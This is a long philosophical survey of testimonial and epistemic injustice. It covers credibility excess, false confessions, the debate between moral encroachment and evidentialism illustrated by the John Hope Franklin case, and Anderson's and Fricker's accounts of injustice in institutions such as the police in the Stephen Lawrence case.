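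Giving some speakers too much credibility can distort a community's beliefs even if nobody is dishonest. In the simulations in *Credibility Excess as an Epistemic Injustice*, people repeatedly choose between a familiar treatment and a new one that is better. Everyone reports results with 85% reliability, but members of a dominant group treat one another's reports as more reliable than that. As a result, the community settles on the better treatment less often. When it does settle on it, the dominant group becomes confident of the truth sooner than everyone else, and the paper concludes that this does the others an injustice. That seems doubtful, because the dominant group has this head start only in the runs that end well. In unlucky runs, the same excess trust makes the group quicker to abandon the better treatment.

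The people wronged by the excess are easier to identify in the DES case. The researchers who had found that the drug didn't work could reasonably expect doctors to weigh their results fairly against the companies' claims, though they could not have complained if a better study had reduced their influence. The patients suffered far more, but most of them suffered as patients, not as speakers who were disbelieved. The case is therefore clearer evidence that excess credibility is dangerous than that it is a testimonial injustice of Fricker's kind, especially since the doctors' trust in the companies need not have come from prejudice about a social group.

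### Lackey's case against matching credibility to the evidence

Lackey argues that a hearer can give a speaker the credibility that the evidence supports and still wrong her. In another version of her story about male scientists, the men correctly judge that their female colleagues are reliable. But each man assumes, without evidence, that he is more reliable than any woman, so he keeps his own opinion whenever a woman reports something that conflicts with it.

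Lackey thinks the rule would still miss a second wrong even if it also required hearers to believe or disbelieve what they hear in line with the evidence. This wrong is the men's inflated view of themselves, which lowers the women's standing in the group even when nobody is disputing a particular claim. The same would be true if the men overrated one another. Lackey compares this to a government that owes every citizen a $10,000 tax break but gives black citizens exactly that and white citizens $20,000. Black citizens have received what they were owed, but the government has still treated them unjustly.

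Lackey also objects that hearers can control what evidence they have. A sexist who refuses to read his female colleagues' work may judge them in line with the little evidence he has. She thinks we should hold him responsible for the evidence he ought to have had.

Her alternative is the Wide Norm of Credibility. When a hearer assesses the relevant members of a conversation or community, including himself, he should match his assessment of each to the evidence that they are offering the truth. This includes both the evidence he has and the evidence he should have. He should believe, disbelieve or withhold judgment accordingly.

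Lackey applies the norm to the case of Lara McLeod, who told the police that her sister's fiancé had raped her. The police accepted his version and charged McLeod with making a false report and her sister with obstructing justice. The charges were later dropped, and the police admitted mistakes. The relevant speakers are McLeod, her sister and the fiancé. Lackey argues that somebody had to be lying, so the police could not believe him without treating the sisters as liars. If the police had only given the sisters too little credibility, they might have closed the case, but they brought charges because they also gave the fiancé too much. They also fell short of the norm by knowing too little, since the police chief later conceded that his officers had not investigated further before charging the sister.

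The Wide Norm departs less from Fricker than it first appears to. A hearer can satisfy its comparative part by judging each speaker correctly, one at a time, which Fricker already says hearers should do. Lackey's addition is that a woman may complain when a man gets too much credibility, and the tax example makes this plausible. Like the rule it replaces, her norm applies only if the hearer makes an assessment, so it does not condemn the scientists who never think of assessing their female colleagues. Lackey recognises that hearers are sometimes obliged to make such assessments, but she leaves that duty out of the norm.

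### How favourable stereotypes harm the people they favour

In the cases so far, one person gets too much credibility and someone else is harmed. Davis (2016), in *Typecasts, Tokens, and Spokespersons*, argues that the excess can also wrong the person who gets it. In one of her examples, a man in a shop asks another customer where to find dryer sheets. When she tells him she doesn't work there, he replies that he knows that, "but you're a woman!" In another, students stuck on an algebra problem ask an Asian American student for help because they have heard that Asian Americans are good at mathematics.

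Davis thinks these hearers treat the person as interchangeable with anyone else from the same group. One result is typecasting, in which people assume someone is an expert on whatever they associate with her group. The philosopher Uma Narayan, who is Indian, recalls that Westerners kept asking her about Tibetan Buddhism. She started answering that she knew as little about it as they probably knew about Mexican Catholicism.

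A more serious result is what Davis calls compulsory representation, in which others include someone only as a voice for her group. The risk is greatest for "tokens", the very few members of their group in some setting. Davis describes a black woman who was the only person of colour in a seminar on an article about black males. When the discussion flagged, the professor turned to her and asked what her experience with this would be. Such a student risks embarrassment if she has nothing to say, and if she answers, the class may take her to be speaking for all black people.

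Answering these requests also takes time. One African American assistant professor felt unable to refuse a senior colleague's request to contribute to a forum on reparations, a subject outside the professor's expertise. Davis calls this epistemic exploitation, because institutions rely on such work but often do not pay for it or recognise it as work. The extra credibility also does not carry over to other subjects. A Latina professor reported that colleagues singled her out whenever they needed someone to speak about the Latino population but otherwise ignored her research.

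Excess credibility may not be what makes these cases wrong. If the woman in the shop does know where the dryer sheets are, the man's estimate of her knowledge is accurate, but his remark is just as insulting. The assistant professor would have lost as much time to the forum even if reparations had been a specialism. Davis's idea of compulsory representation explains both cases better than the amount of credibility does, because the hearers are interested in the person only as a member of a group. The excess itself seems to matter more in an example from Lackey. If someone assumes that a black man is an expert on drugs just because he is black, the man may rightly feel insulted by the suggestion that he would know.

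Davis advises hearers to improve the setting rather than lower the credibility of people they have stereotyped favourably. Hearers who tried to lower it might easily go too far, and she thinks that deficits do more harm overall. They should notice when a speaker is the only member of her group in the room, and whether people keep making the same request of her. Those with more power should sometimes hold back so that others can speak, and sometimes use their position to defend people whom others have misjudged. Hearers should also not assume they know which subjects someone is best suited to talk about. The professor in the seminar, for instance, could have put the question to the whole class.

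### Confessions that are believed too much

A false confession is an odd kind of credibility excess, because the speaker would be much better off if nobody believed him. Lackey reports that DNA evidence had cleared 367 convicted people in the United States since 1989, and that 28% of these cases involved false confessions. One of her examples is Juan Rivera, a nineteen-year-old former special education student whom detectives in Illinois questioned for four days about the rape and murder of a child. He denied any knowledge of the crime until about midnight on the fourth day, when he broke down. Within hours he signed a confession that the investigators had typed, but it contained so many errors that the state's attorney sent them back for another.

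DNA tests later showed that semen from the scene was not Rivera's, but a jury still convicted him. Juries found him guilty at all three of his trials, and he spent nineteen years in prison before an appeal court overturned his conviction.

Lackey describes this as a contest between two selves, one who confessed under pressure and one who took it back. The jurors could not believe both. Fricker might reply that Rivera suffered an ordinary credibility deficit, since the jurors gave his denials too little weight. Lackey answers that a deficit alone would not explain the verdict. Jurors who distrust a defendant's denials still need some reason to think him guilty, and in many such cases the confession is the main reason they have.

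The odds rule shows how a confession can mislead jurors. Suppose 60% of guilty suspects would confess. If jurors think that only 1% of innocent suspects would, a confession multiplies the odds of guilt by 60. But if 20% of innocent, vulnerable teenagers would confess after days of questioning, a confession from one of them should multiply the odds by only 3. These figures are invented, but experiments suggest that people do underestimate how often the innocent confess. In one that Lackey cites, 69% of students signed a confession after researchers falsely accused them of crashing a computer. Admitting to that has much milder consequences than admitting to murder, so the result doesn't apply directly to police interrogations.

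A confession can also change other evidence. In another study, 61% of people who had witnessed a staged theft changed their identification after learning that someone in the line-up had confessed. A jury that hears both the confession and such a witness may think it has two independent pieces of evidence when it has only one.

Lackey calls the wrong in such cases agential testimonial injustice. Interrogators who coerce or deceive a suspect override his ability to decide what to say based on reasons. The state then treats him as trustworthy only in what he said under coercion or deception. She compares this to the courts of ancient Athens, which generally accepted slaves' testimony only if it had been obtained by torture.

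It is less certain that prejudice explains the jurors' part in this. Lackey suggests that a confession leads people to see the speaker as a "criminal", and that this social identity attracts prejudice. She also notes that 85% of the juvenile exonerees who had falsely confessed were African American. But she recognises a simpler explanation, that most people can't imagine confessing to a crime they didn't commit. A juror who reasons this way may be making an honest mistake. The interrogators wrong the suspect whether or not any juror is prejudiced, because they extract his confession by coercion or deceit.

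### When excess only misleads the hearer

Jurors can also make honest mistakes when they rely on experts. At Audrey Edmunds's trial in 1996, doctors testified that three symptoms in a baby could only have come from violent shaking, and that whoever was last with the baby before it lost consciousness must have shaken it. No witness had seen Edmunds shake the baby, and it had no other apparent signs of injury. The jury convicted her of reckless homicide, and she received an eighteen-year sentence. Research from 2001 onwards showed that the symptoms could have other causes and that a baby might stay conscious for hours or days after an injury.

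Lackey treats this as an injustice caused by giving experts too much credibility, since one kind of testimony outweighed everything in Edmunds's favour. This description is right only if the jurors trusted the doctors more than the evidence available in 1996 supported. If the doctors accurately reported what nearly all specialists then believed, the jurors may have faithfully followed misleading evidence. The conviction would still have been a terrible error, but the jurors would not have given anyone too much credibility. If instead they stopped weighing the other evidence because the witnesses were doctors, Edmunds would have a complaint against them, because jurors undertake to weigh all of the evidence.

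Someone who read the same doctors' claims in a magazine and believed them just as uncritically would owe Edmunds much less. If he had no say in her case and did not spread the claims, his excessive trust would mainly harm himself. The family doctor's patients also mainly harm themselves by trusting him too much, since they have neither demeaned him nor passed over a specialist with a claim to be heard.

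## Evidence alone, or moral stakes as well

Cal misjudges Elspeth because he thinks women are worse at directions than his evidence suggests. Suppose instead that women in Glasgow really did send strangers the wrong way more often than men did, and that Cal's evidence showed this. He could then trust Elspeth less because she is a woman and still give her the credibility that the evidence supports. Philosophers disagree about whether she would have grounds for complaint.

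According to evidentialism, only evidence bears on whether a belief is justified. On this view Cal does enough if he takes account of everything he knows about Elspeth, including statistics about women. According to moral encroachment, the moral stakes of a belief can change how much evidence it needs. On this view, Cal may need more than a statistic before he dismisses Elspeth, because of what he would be doing to her. The two sides argue mostly about beliefs in general.

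### The historian and the coat check

In the summer of 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin gave a dinner for friends at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where he had been the first black member. He was to receive the Presidential Medal of Freedom, the highest civilian honour in the United States, the next day. As he walked through the club, a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. He patiently told her that the attendants all wore uniforms and that one of them could perhaps help her.

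Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, asks what kind of mistake the woman made. The woman does not seem to have neglected the base rate, which is how common something is in a group before looking at the particular case. Gendler illustrates that mistake with an example from a CIA handbook. An American pilot who identifies planes correctly 80% of the time reports an attack by a Cambodian fighter, in an area where 85% of the fighters are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. Most people conclude that he is probably right, but the probability is only 41%. The odds that the plane was Cambodian were 15 to 85 before he spoke, and his report multiplies them by 4.

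The woman at the club followed the base rate, knowingly or not, since very few members were black and nearly all the attendants were. Basu's *Radical Moral Encroachment* gives figures for a similar club. On a busy night it has 500 guests, 5 of whom are black, and 50 staff, all of whom are black, so the chance that a black man in the lobby is on the staff is 50 in 55, or about 91%. The male guests and staff all wear tuxedos, so Agnes, a guest looking for someone to fetch her coat, can't tell from a black man's clothes whether he works there. She concludes that he does. Basu considers this a clear case of racism, although most people would believe that it will rain tomorrow if the forecast gave a 90% chance.

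### Gendler's dilemma

Gendler thinks that people who reject racism but live in a society shaped by it lose something whatever they do. If they ignore how race correlates with jobs, income or crime, they lose relevant information. If they pay attention to it, unwanted associations come to mind, and suppressing them takes effort. Her "sad conclusion" is that such a society seems to make it impossible to be "both rational and equitable".

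She supports both halves of the dilemma with experiments. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues asked people about insurers who charged more in riskier neighbourhoods. Most participants accepted this, but many of them, especially liberals, rejected the figures once they learned that the risk was linked to the neighbourhoods' racial make-up. Gendler regards this as self-censorship. She allows, however, that someone who takes the figures into account, and so does not neglect the base rate, might still decide that insurers should not price by them, so as to spread the cost fairly.

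For the other half, Gendler cites work by Jennifer Richeson and colleagues, in which white students talked to either a black or a white experimenter and then took a test of self-control. They had to name the colour of the ink in which the name of a different colour was printed. On average, students did worse after talking to the black experimenter, and the decline was greatest in those who had most readily associated black people with negative words in an earlier test. Gendler infers that they had tired themselves out by suppressing those associations.

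That is a modest loss, and people may be able to avoid some of it. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* argues that what people have learned about a group affects them only when something activates it, and that they can arrange their surroundings to activate it less often. For instance, an editor could read manuscripts without the authors' names. But a hearer usually can't do this face to face, so he still needs to know whether it is fair to let the statistic influence him.

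### Confidence, belief and action

Gendler moves quickly from what a rational person would think to how that person would behave. Three questions with different answers lie between the two: how confident the person should be, when they may treat the matter as settled, and when they may act.

A degree of belief, or credence, doesn't have to reach any particular level. It only has to fit the evidence. What needs justifying is the choice of statistic, because everyone belongs to many groups and the figures for those groups differ. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, argues that a person may adopt the figure for one group only if she has reason to think that it is the relevant group. (Anyone who discounts a warning about AI because most past prophecies of doom were false has to make the same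 choice.)

The woman at the Cosmos Club chose badly. Franklin was a black man in the lobby, but he was also not wearing a uniform, and the club's attendants wore uniforms. Suppose the club had Basu's numbers and one of its 50 attendants had taken off his uniform. Six black men would then have been in ordinary clothes, five of them guests, so the chance that Franklin was an attendant would have been about 17%. Only Agnes, who has no uniforms to go by, can argue for 91%.

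Even a well-founded credence of 91% does not settle whether Agnes may believe outright that the man is on the staff. Bolinger discusses a closely related attitude she calls acceptance. Someone who accepts a claim stops considering that it might be false, pays less attention to further evidence and is ready to act on it. Agnes could instead think he is probably on the staff and keep the question open.

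Courts provide some evidence that a high probability is not always enough to settle a question. In one of Bolinger's examples, 500 people are in the stands at an event that sold only 25 tickets. There is a 95% chance that any given spectator didn't pay, but it seems wrong to fine someone for that reason alone. In another, a bus injures a man in a town where one company runs 90% of the buses. That figure seems too little to hold the company liable, though the word of an eyewitness who is only 80% reliable might be enough. Bolinger mentions one possible reason for the difference. If the witness were wrong, something such as bad light would have to explain the mistake, but no special explanation would be needed if the bus belonged to the other company, which runs one bus in ten.

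Whether to act depends on what there is to gain and lose. The odds that Agnes is right are 10 to 1, so handing over her ticket makes sense only if the insult to a guest would be less than ten times as bad as the wait for her coat. That is doubtful, given how small a nuisance the wait is. If she simply asked the man whether he knew where to find an attendant, she would need far less confidence, because the question would hardly offend a guest. A high credence can therefore be reasonable when an order is not. (The woman who gave Franklin the order would have been rude to an attendant too.)

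The participants in this debate disagree about whether moral stakes affect what we should believe. None of them denies that the stakes affect how we should act.

### How the stakes might raise the bar for belief

Basu's strongest argument begins with a gap in evidentialism. A belief needs strong enough evidence, but the evidence doesn't determine how strong it has to be. Suppose a waiter is "pretty sure" that none of the dishes contain nuts. That is enough for a diner who dislikes nuts but not for one with a deadly allergy, though both have the same evidence. Basu notes that the philosopher Richard Rudner made a similar point about science in 1953, arguing that the evidence a hypothesis needs depends on how serious a mistake would be. If a danger to health can raise the standard of evidence, the danger of treating someone unjustly might raise it too.

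Encroachers disagree about whether true beliefs can wrong the people they are about. Mark Schroeder thinks only false beliefs can. In his view, a false belief that a black man is on the staff diminishes him in a way that adds to a long history of injustice. Basu thinks true beliefs can wrong people too. Her example in *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs* is someone who believes, because of a diner's race, that he is a bad tipper. Even if the believer is a waiter who has read that black diners tip less on average, and the diner does leave a small tip, Basu thinks the waiter wrongs him. She accepts that facts can't be racist, but points out that racism can produce them, and she asks people to take extra care when drawing conclusions from such facts.

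Sarah Moss says the mistake is forgetting that the person may be an exception to the statistic. Her view is more demanding, because it applies even to someone who thinks only that the diner will *probably* tip badly.

Bolinger argues that a person who accepts a claim too easily exposes others to the risk that she will act on it. This argument doesn't require that a belief can wrong anyone by itself. One such mistake might be trivial, but Franklin faced it from many people, and a group whose members keep facing it loses chances to show authority and high status. Bolinger compares this to a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a thousand torturers each press a button that increases a victim's pain imperceptibly. Each of them does something seriously wrong because of what the others are doing. The woman at the club should likewise take into account her share in the larger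 pattern of mistakes, and then even a small chance of error outweighs the convenience of getting her coat sooner.

Bolinger's account explains why the same evidence is sometimes enough. A guest who wants a drink may take Franklin for an attendant and walk over to him, if he knows that all attendants wear nameplates and that he will notice Franklin has none before he speaks. Someone reading in bed about the bus accident may conclude that the larger company was to blame, because nothing he does will affect it. But these examples also help the evidentialist. The stakes depend entirely on what the person is going to do, which suggests that acceptance is partly a plan for action. If so, an evidentialist could agree with nearly everything Bolinger says about acceptance but deny that it applies to belief. Bolinger does not take a side on whether acceptance and belief are the same.

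### Gardiner's case that the fault is bad reasoning

In *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment*, Gardiner argues that the people in these examples reason badly by ordinary standards, so the standards don't need to change. The woman at the club ignored Franklin's clothes and probably his manner, since he was showing friends around. He was also eighty, unusually old for an attendant. According to Gardiner, people often give race and gender too much weight even when other facts are more informative.

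They also exaggerate what the statistics show. Gardiner points out that very few people of any race commit robbery, so a difference between groups is almost no evidence that a stranger in the street is a robber. If one group's rate were 2 in 1,000 and another's 1 in 1,000, members of the first would be twice as likely to be robbers, but 99.8% of them would not be.

If Agnes has no such excuse, Gardiner can still say that she should have stopped at "probably". If we know that 95% of the birds in an aviary are yellow and that one bird has died, we may conclude that it was probably yellow, but not that it was yellow, even though nothing moral is at stake in its colour. Gardiner allows that a statistic might support a tentative belief, provided that the believer gives it up readily. While she was working on the paper in a café, two young men asked how her homework was going. She didn't mind the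 guess, which was reasonable enough, but she did mind that they kept doubting her after she told them she was writing a book chapter.

Gardiner also thinks that encroachment would lead to odd combinations of beliefs. A teacher who believed that half his class would do better than average, but refused to believe that anyone would do worse, might be kind but would not be rational. And sometimes we need base rates to understand an individual's position. We can better appreciate the achievement of a professor whose parents never went to college if we know how unlikely it was.

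This defence explains why prejudice is a mistake, but not why it wrongs anyone. Some evidentialists add that people have a moral duty to follow the evidence. *In Defense of Moral Evidentialism* (Ryan, 2015) defends such a duty, and *An argument for moral evidentialism* (Weber, 2024) bases a slightly restricted version on the ethics of assertion. Weber argues that we should not believe what we must not assert, and must not assert what our evidence doesn't suggest. If so, the jurors who convicted Tom Robinson broke a moral duty simply by departing from the evidence. But anyone who misreads the evidence through carelessness breaks the same duty, and Fricker's point was that carelessness does not insult a speaker as prejudice does.

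Encroachers have an answer to Gardiner too. In Basu's tuxedo case, the evidence that the woman at the Cosmos Club overlooked is absent, yet Agnes's belief still seems objectionable. Basu adds that it would seem objectionable however many black staff the club employed, whereas anyone would accept a belief that it will rain if the chance of rain were high enough. She isn't troubled by the criticism that encroachment makes justification depend on complicated social facts, since most of what people owe one another depends on such facts.

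Strict evidentialism also cannot explain the duty not to rely on a weak statistic when better evidence is easy to get. Gardiner is sympathetic to this duty but recognises that it conflicts with judging a belief only by the evidence the person already has. Lackey's sexist exploits that restriction by refusing to read his female colleagues' work. Gardiner's diagnosis still seems right for Franklin and for most real cases, because real people nearly always have other evidence to look at. Encroachment matters mainly in cases like Agnes's, where there is no other evidence to look at.

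### Charity to one person at another's expense

In *Morality Does Not Encroach*, Goodsell and Hawthorne (2024) argue that encroachers can't consistently ask people to be more charitable in their credences. They imagine Victor, who is visiting a company and wants to impress its managers. He knows that 10 of its 1,000 female employees are in management. When he hears one of the female employees, Joan, talking in the corridor, he thinks there is about a 1% chance that she is a manager.

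If morality required Victor to raise that figure to 2% for every woman in the company, he would expect to find 20 female managers while knowing that there are 10. If he raised it for Joan alone, he would have to lower it for someone else, which would be unfair to women he happened not to hear. Rejecting the laws of probability would not help him. Suppose he could bet 1 point on each woman and receive slightly less than 100 points if she was a manager. Taking all 1,000 bets would guarantee a loss, so he has to turn some down, and he then treats those women as having about a 1% chance of being managers.

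In *Moral Obligation and Epistemic Risk*, Johnson King and Babic (2020) argue that morality can affect rational credences. They also think people are hardly ever obliged to match their confidence in an individual case to a population's statistics, because they usually know something that sets the individual apart. Goodsell and Hawthorne reply that this is irrelevant. They grant that Joan's accent or her office may well be a reason to raise the figure for her, but argue that raising it beyond what the evidence supports, for moral reasons, would still disadvantage someone else.

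They extend the argument to cases in which Victor doesn't know how many of the 1,000 women are managers. Suppose he picks 300 of them at random and learns that none is a manager. If 100 of the 1,000 were managers, the chance of missing them all would be about one in a hundred million billion. To remain hopeful, he would have to suspect that something had rigged his selection.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants moral stakes to alter credences. It is less serious for Bolinger, who lets people match their credence to a relevant statistic and objects only if they treat the matter as settled. Goodsell and Hawthorne think this limited view leaves out much of what encroachers want to condemn, since people resent being under suspicion even when nobody has reached a conclusion about them. But if Victor can't avoid thinking that most of these women are probably not managers, it is hard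 to see how he wrongs them by thinking so.

Goodsell and Hawthorne think the main wrong lies in what people do. In one of their cases, a union organiser, Sally, visits a club where nearly everyone of her ethnicity is on the staff. She sees Jim, who shares her ethnicity, assumes he works there, and introduces herself, hoping to recruit him. Jim is actually a member of the club and an eminent scholar. Sally has the same kind of evidence as the woman who met Franklin and makes the same mistake, but she doesn't clearly wrong Jim.

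In Basu's opposing example, Nathaniel, a visitor from the North, counts the staff at the Cosmos Club by counting black people. He mistakenly includes Franklin and leaves without speaking to him. Basu thinks that Nathaniel wrongs Franklin, and even wrongs the attendants he counts correctly. Goodsell and Hawthorne suspect that we disapprove of Nathaniel because he treats people as items to count. Their comparison is more convincing, because Sally doesn't do this and the sense that she has wronged anyone mostly disappears.

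### When the statistic is about the speaker

The same disagreements arise when an accurate statistic makes a speaker look unreliable. Suppose a shop owner hires Rosa as a clerk. She comes from a poor district where the schools barely teach arithmetic. She tells him a supplier has overcharged him by £100. He knows that new clerks from those schools are right only 20% of the time when they report such errors, compared with 80% for other new clerks.

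An evidentialist would have him start at 20% and then consider what else he knows about Rosa. If she did the accounts for her family's business for years, that may matter much more than where she went to school. He should revise his opinion as soon as she shows him the figures, but he shouldn't rate her as more credible just to be kind. Goodsell and Hawthorne would also have him base his beliefs on the evidence, and would judge him by how he treats her.

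Bolinger could accept the 20% figure if the schools really are the relevant comparison, but would not let the employer dismiss the report. If every employer dismissed such reports, clerks from the district would never get a chance to show what they could do. Moss would also object if he concluded that Rosa was probably wrong without considering that she might differ from her schoolmates. Basu would ask him to remember that the figure is low because of unjust schooling, and to demand more evidence before believing that Rosa had made a mistake, even if she had.

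They can all agree that he should check the invoice. If checking takes £5 worth of his time, a 20% chance of saving £100 is easily worth it. So a speaker's low credibility is not always a good reason to ignore her. A hearer who thinks it always is has confused his confidence in her with the confidence he needs before acting on what she says.

If he can't check and must decide today whether to pay, which view he holds matters less than one might expect. Under encroachment, he may have to avoid believing outright that Rosa is wrong, but he still isn't entitled to believe that she is right. On either view, he has to weigh the 20% chance that she is right and the downsides of each choice, including any injury to her.

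Some testimony seems to call for a lower standard of evidence. Basu thinks the long history of disbelieving women who report sexual assault may reduce the evidence that a hearer needs to believe such a report. She doubts that any general principle will determine when moral stakes raise the standard and when they lower it. *Moral Encroachment and Positive Profiling* raises a related difficulty. It discusses racial generalisations whose high stakes seem to make beliefs easier to justify, although defenders of moral encroachment usually appeal to high stakes to explain why racial profiling is unjustified.

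Goodsell and Hawthorne describe a man who doesn't believe a friend's report of an assault because he has credible but false medical advice that a treatment she received can cause false memories. They regard his doubt as distasteful but justified. If Basu is right that the bar for belief should be lower, he might have owed her belief despite the advice. But suppose the friend also names her attacker to a police officer. Believing her means believing that the named man did it. The history of disbelief therefore gives the officer a reason to lower the bar for a belief that would gravely wrong the man if he were innocent. An evidentialist officer would fit his confidence to the evidence and use the stakes for both people to decide what to do next, beginning with a proper investigation.

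## The view that institutions, more than individuals, must be just

The shop owner can check Rosa's invoice, but every new employer will doubt Rosa in the same way because of the schools she went to, and employers can't change that by examining their consciences. Problems like this led the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson to argue that testimonial justice has to be a virtue of social institutions as well as of hearers.

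### How small judgments add up

Anderson (2012), in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, compares credibility with income and wealth. A society can't control the distribution of wealth by policing each sale, because that distribution is the combined effect of millions of sales. Anderson thinks the same is true of credibility.

Some invented figures show how this could happen. To reach a senior post, two equally able candidates must each convince ten people in turn, from teachers to recruiters and managers. Each of the ten believes members of the first candidate's group 90% of the time and members of the second's 85% of the time. If the ten decide independently, the first candidate has a 35% chance of success and the second has a 20% chance. None of the ten is likely to notice the five-point gap, because a hearer would need records of his judgments about nearly 700 people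 from each group to have a good chance of detecting it. A large employer could get that many by pooling its managers' records.

Christman (2012), in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson*, explains that Anderson calls wrongs between particular people "transactional" and wrongs at the level of a whole society "structural". Anderson thinks individual virtue is useless or even counterproductive against some structural wrongs. Fricker later credited Anderson, in her keynote at the University of Bristol conference, with expanding testimonial injustice from a purely transactional idea to one that is also structural.

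### Credibility gaps without a prejudiced hearer

Anderson's argument depends on three ordinary habits of hearers, which Schlüter (2021) describes in detail in *Resisting Epistemic Injustices*. One is relying on markers of credibility, such as a degree or "correct" pronunciation. Hearers use these markers because they are often informative, but segregation gives some groups much less access to them.

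Rosa's classmates and Arthur, the self-taught accountant whom Simon turned away, are victims of this in different ways. Most of the classmates are bad at arithmetic. The injustice to them happened at school, before any employer listened to them. Fricker calls it distributive epistemic injustice, an unfair distribution of goods such as education. Arthur knows his subject and lacks only the marker. An employer could help him by offering every applicant a practical test, but only better schools would help the classmates.

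People also tend to favour their own group, including by trusting its members more. Anderson calls this ethnocentrism and thinks it can be innocent. It does more damage when one group holds most of the powerful positions. For example, interviewers might each add five points to the credibility of applicants from their own group. If 90% of interviewers belong to group A and the rest to group B, applicants from A gain 4.5 points on average and those from B gain half a point. If the interviewers were evenly split, both groups would gain 2.5 points, though each interviewer would be as biased as before.

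The third habit is the shared-reality bias, the tendency of people who spend time together to interpret the world in the same way. If rich and poor people rarely meet, the rich may struggle to understand what the poor tell them. This contributes to what Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice, in which a society lacks adequate words for some people's experiences, such as sexual harassment before the term existed.

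### Integration and its critics

Anderson argues that these habits turn into injustice mainly because of segregation along lines of inequality, so her main remedy is integration, by which she means people from different groups associating as equals in every area of life. Sharing a building isn't enough if one group manages and the other cleans.

Schlüter notes that this fits with research suggesting that frequent contact between groups of equal status reduces prejudice. Integration can also improve how a group handles evidence. Madva (2019), in *The Inevitability of Aiming for Virtue*, cites a study by Samuel Sommers in which racially diverse juries considered more perspectives and recalled testimony more accurately than homogeneous ones.

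Anderson also wants to integrate the people and institutions that carry out inquiry, and to improve the principles by which institutions gather and assess testimony. A police force could require officers to take a statement from every witness before deciding what happened, and a complaints panel could have to give written reasons for disbelieving someone. Samaržija and Cerovac (2021), in *The Institutional Preconditions of Epistemic Justice*, go further and assign institutions the task of remedying epistemic injustice. They argue that people who call for individual virtue overlook the social inequalities that keep reproducing that injustice.

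Schlüter agrees that segregation does great harm but thinks Anderson underrates the value of spaces that excluded groups create for themselves. Gay people, for example, had ways of telling one another that they were oppressed long before wider society had the word "homophobia". Groups need somewhere to develop such ideas without justifying them to outsiders at every step. Integration can also spread a small minority so thinly that each member becomes a token, like the black woman in Davis's seminar. These objections count against making integration the only remedy, but they don't weaken Anderson's diagnosis.

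### The police and Duwayne Brooks

A gang of white teenagers stabbed Stephen Lawrence, a black eighteen-year-old, to death in the London borough of Greenwich on 22 April 1993. He had been waiting at a bus stop with his friend Duwayne Brooks, who was also black. The police who came to the scene assumed there had been a fight and mistook Brooks's distress for hostility. Brooks knew where the attackers had last been, but nobody suggested taking him along to search for them. The only senior officer who arrived before the ambulance did not try to find out from him what had happened.

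Fricker discusses the case in *Silence and Institutional Prejudice*, using the report of the public inquiry led by Sir William Macpherson. She argues that the police's failure to listen to Brooks was probably a main cause of the failed investigation, because they missed evidence they could have collected only at the scene. The police later treated Lawrence's mother, Doreen, in a similar way. When she asked them questions, a senior detective remarked that someone had obviously primed her.

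Macpherson called the Metropolitan Police "institutionally racist", and its commissioner feared people would take this to mean that most officers were racists. Fricker explains how a force can be prejudiced even if its officers are not prejudiced as private individuals. The administrator of a music society may privately not care if it folds, because its rehearsals fill the parking on his street, but in his role he works sincerely for its survival. Similarly, an officer with no racist views at home may go along with racist jokes and stereotypes at work, and backing out then looks like disloyalty to his colleagues. A member of the Black Police Association told the inquiry that black officers generally conformed to this culture too. Fricker considers passively going along with racism a way of being racist, so she does not mean to excuse anyone.

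### What it takes for an institution to have a virtue

If an institution can have a vice that its members lack in private, it may be able to have virtues in the same way. Someone who calls a jury fair-minded may mean that the individual jurors are fair-minded, that they behave that way as a body, or that trial by jury is a fair system. Fricker (2009), in *Can There Be Institutional Virtues?*, argues that good members do not always make a good institution. In an example from the philosopher Reza Lahroodi, the members of a church committee are all open-minded about gay rights but become closed-minded when they meet, perhaps because each wants to seem loyal to the church. Fricker also argues that good rules are not enough, comparing them to a skeleton that does nothing until people put flesh on it.

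Fricker's own account borrows from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's work on joint commitment. A group has the virtue of testimonial justice if its members jointly commit to neutralising prejudice in their judgments of speakers and reliably succeed. The members need not all care equally. On an appointments committee, a few may believe strongly in equal opportunities while the rest go along as "passengers". Fricker would call the committee virtuous even if every member were a passenger, as long as they followed good procedures in the right spirit and got good results.

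Fricker does not count a jury as fair-minded if its members are prejudiced in different directions and their prejudices happen to cancel out, since its fairness is an accident. The evenly split interviewers also treat both groups alike only because their biases offset each other. If the split came about by chance, Fricker's verdict seems right for them too. But an employer who arranged it on purpose, and checked that it worked, would not be relying on luck. Courts do something similar when they let prosecution and defence each argue one side. Such an institution seems to deserve credit for justice even if none of its interviewers does. An applicant might still object to the interviewer who marked her down, as Luzzi thinks Kelly could object to Alex.

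### A fair hearing as a condition of freedom

Fricker thinks public institutions need this virtue because political freedom depends on it. She draws on the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are free only if they are secure against arbitrary interference. A worker is unfree if her boss can sack her without good reason and she has no redress, even if he never does it. She becomes free when she can effectively contest a dismissal, for example before an industrial tribunal.

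A person can't contest anything if the tribunal disbelieves her out of prejudice. Pettit lists three conditions that protect a person's chance of a proper hearing, but *Epistemic justice as a condition of political freedom?* (Fricker, 2013) argues that none of them guards against this danger. The argument also has some force for people who think freedom is simply the absence of interference, because a boss who knows that tribunals tend to disbelieve workers of a certain kind has less reason to hesitate before sacking one.

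This helps explain why prejudice in a police force matters so much more than Zara's habit of deleting articles. But a tribunal that is careless with everyone, or takes ten years to hear a case, also makes complaints useless and leaves workers at their bosses' mercy. So the argument supports a wider duty than the one Fricker draws from it, a duty to provide competent hearings for all, which makes it as useful to Anderson as to Fricker. Prejudice is still especially bad in one way, because it takes the power to complain away from the people most likely to need it.

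### Lowe's case for criticising ideologies

A fair tribunal may still reject a true complaint if its members have false beliefs about the world. Lowe (2024), in *Testimonial Injustice and the Ideology Which Produces It*, imagines a white juror at Tom Robinson's trial who has completely overcome his prejudice about black people's honesty. But he still believes what his society has taught him about how black men behave, so he doubts that Robinson would do odd jobs for a white girl out of kindness and finds it absurd that Robinson would resist her advances. He votes to convict because of what Lowe calls content prejudice, which is prejudice against a claim regardless of who makes it.

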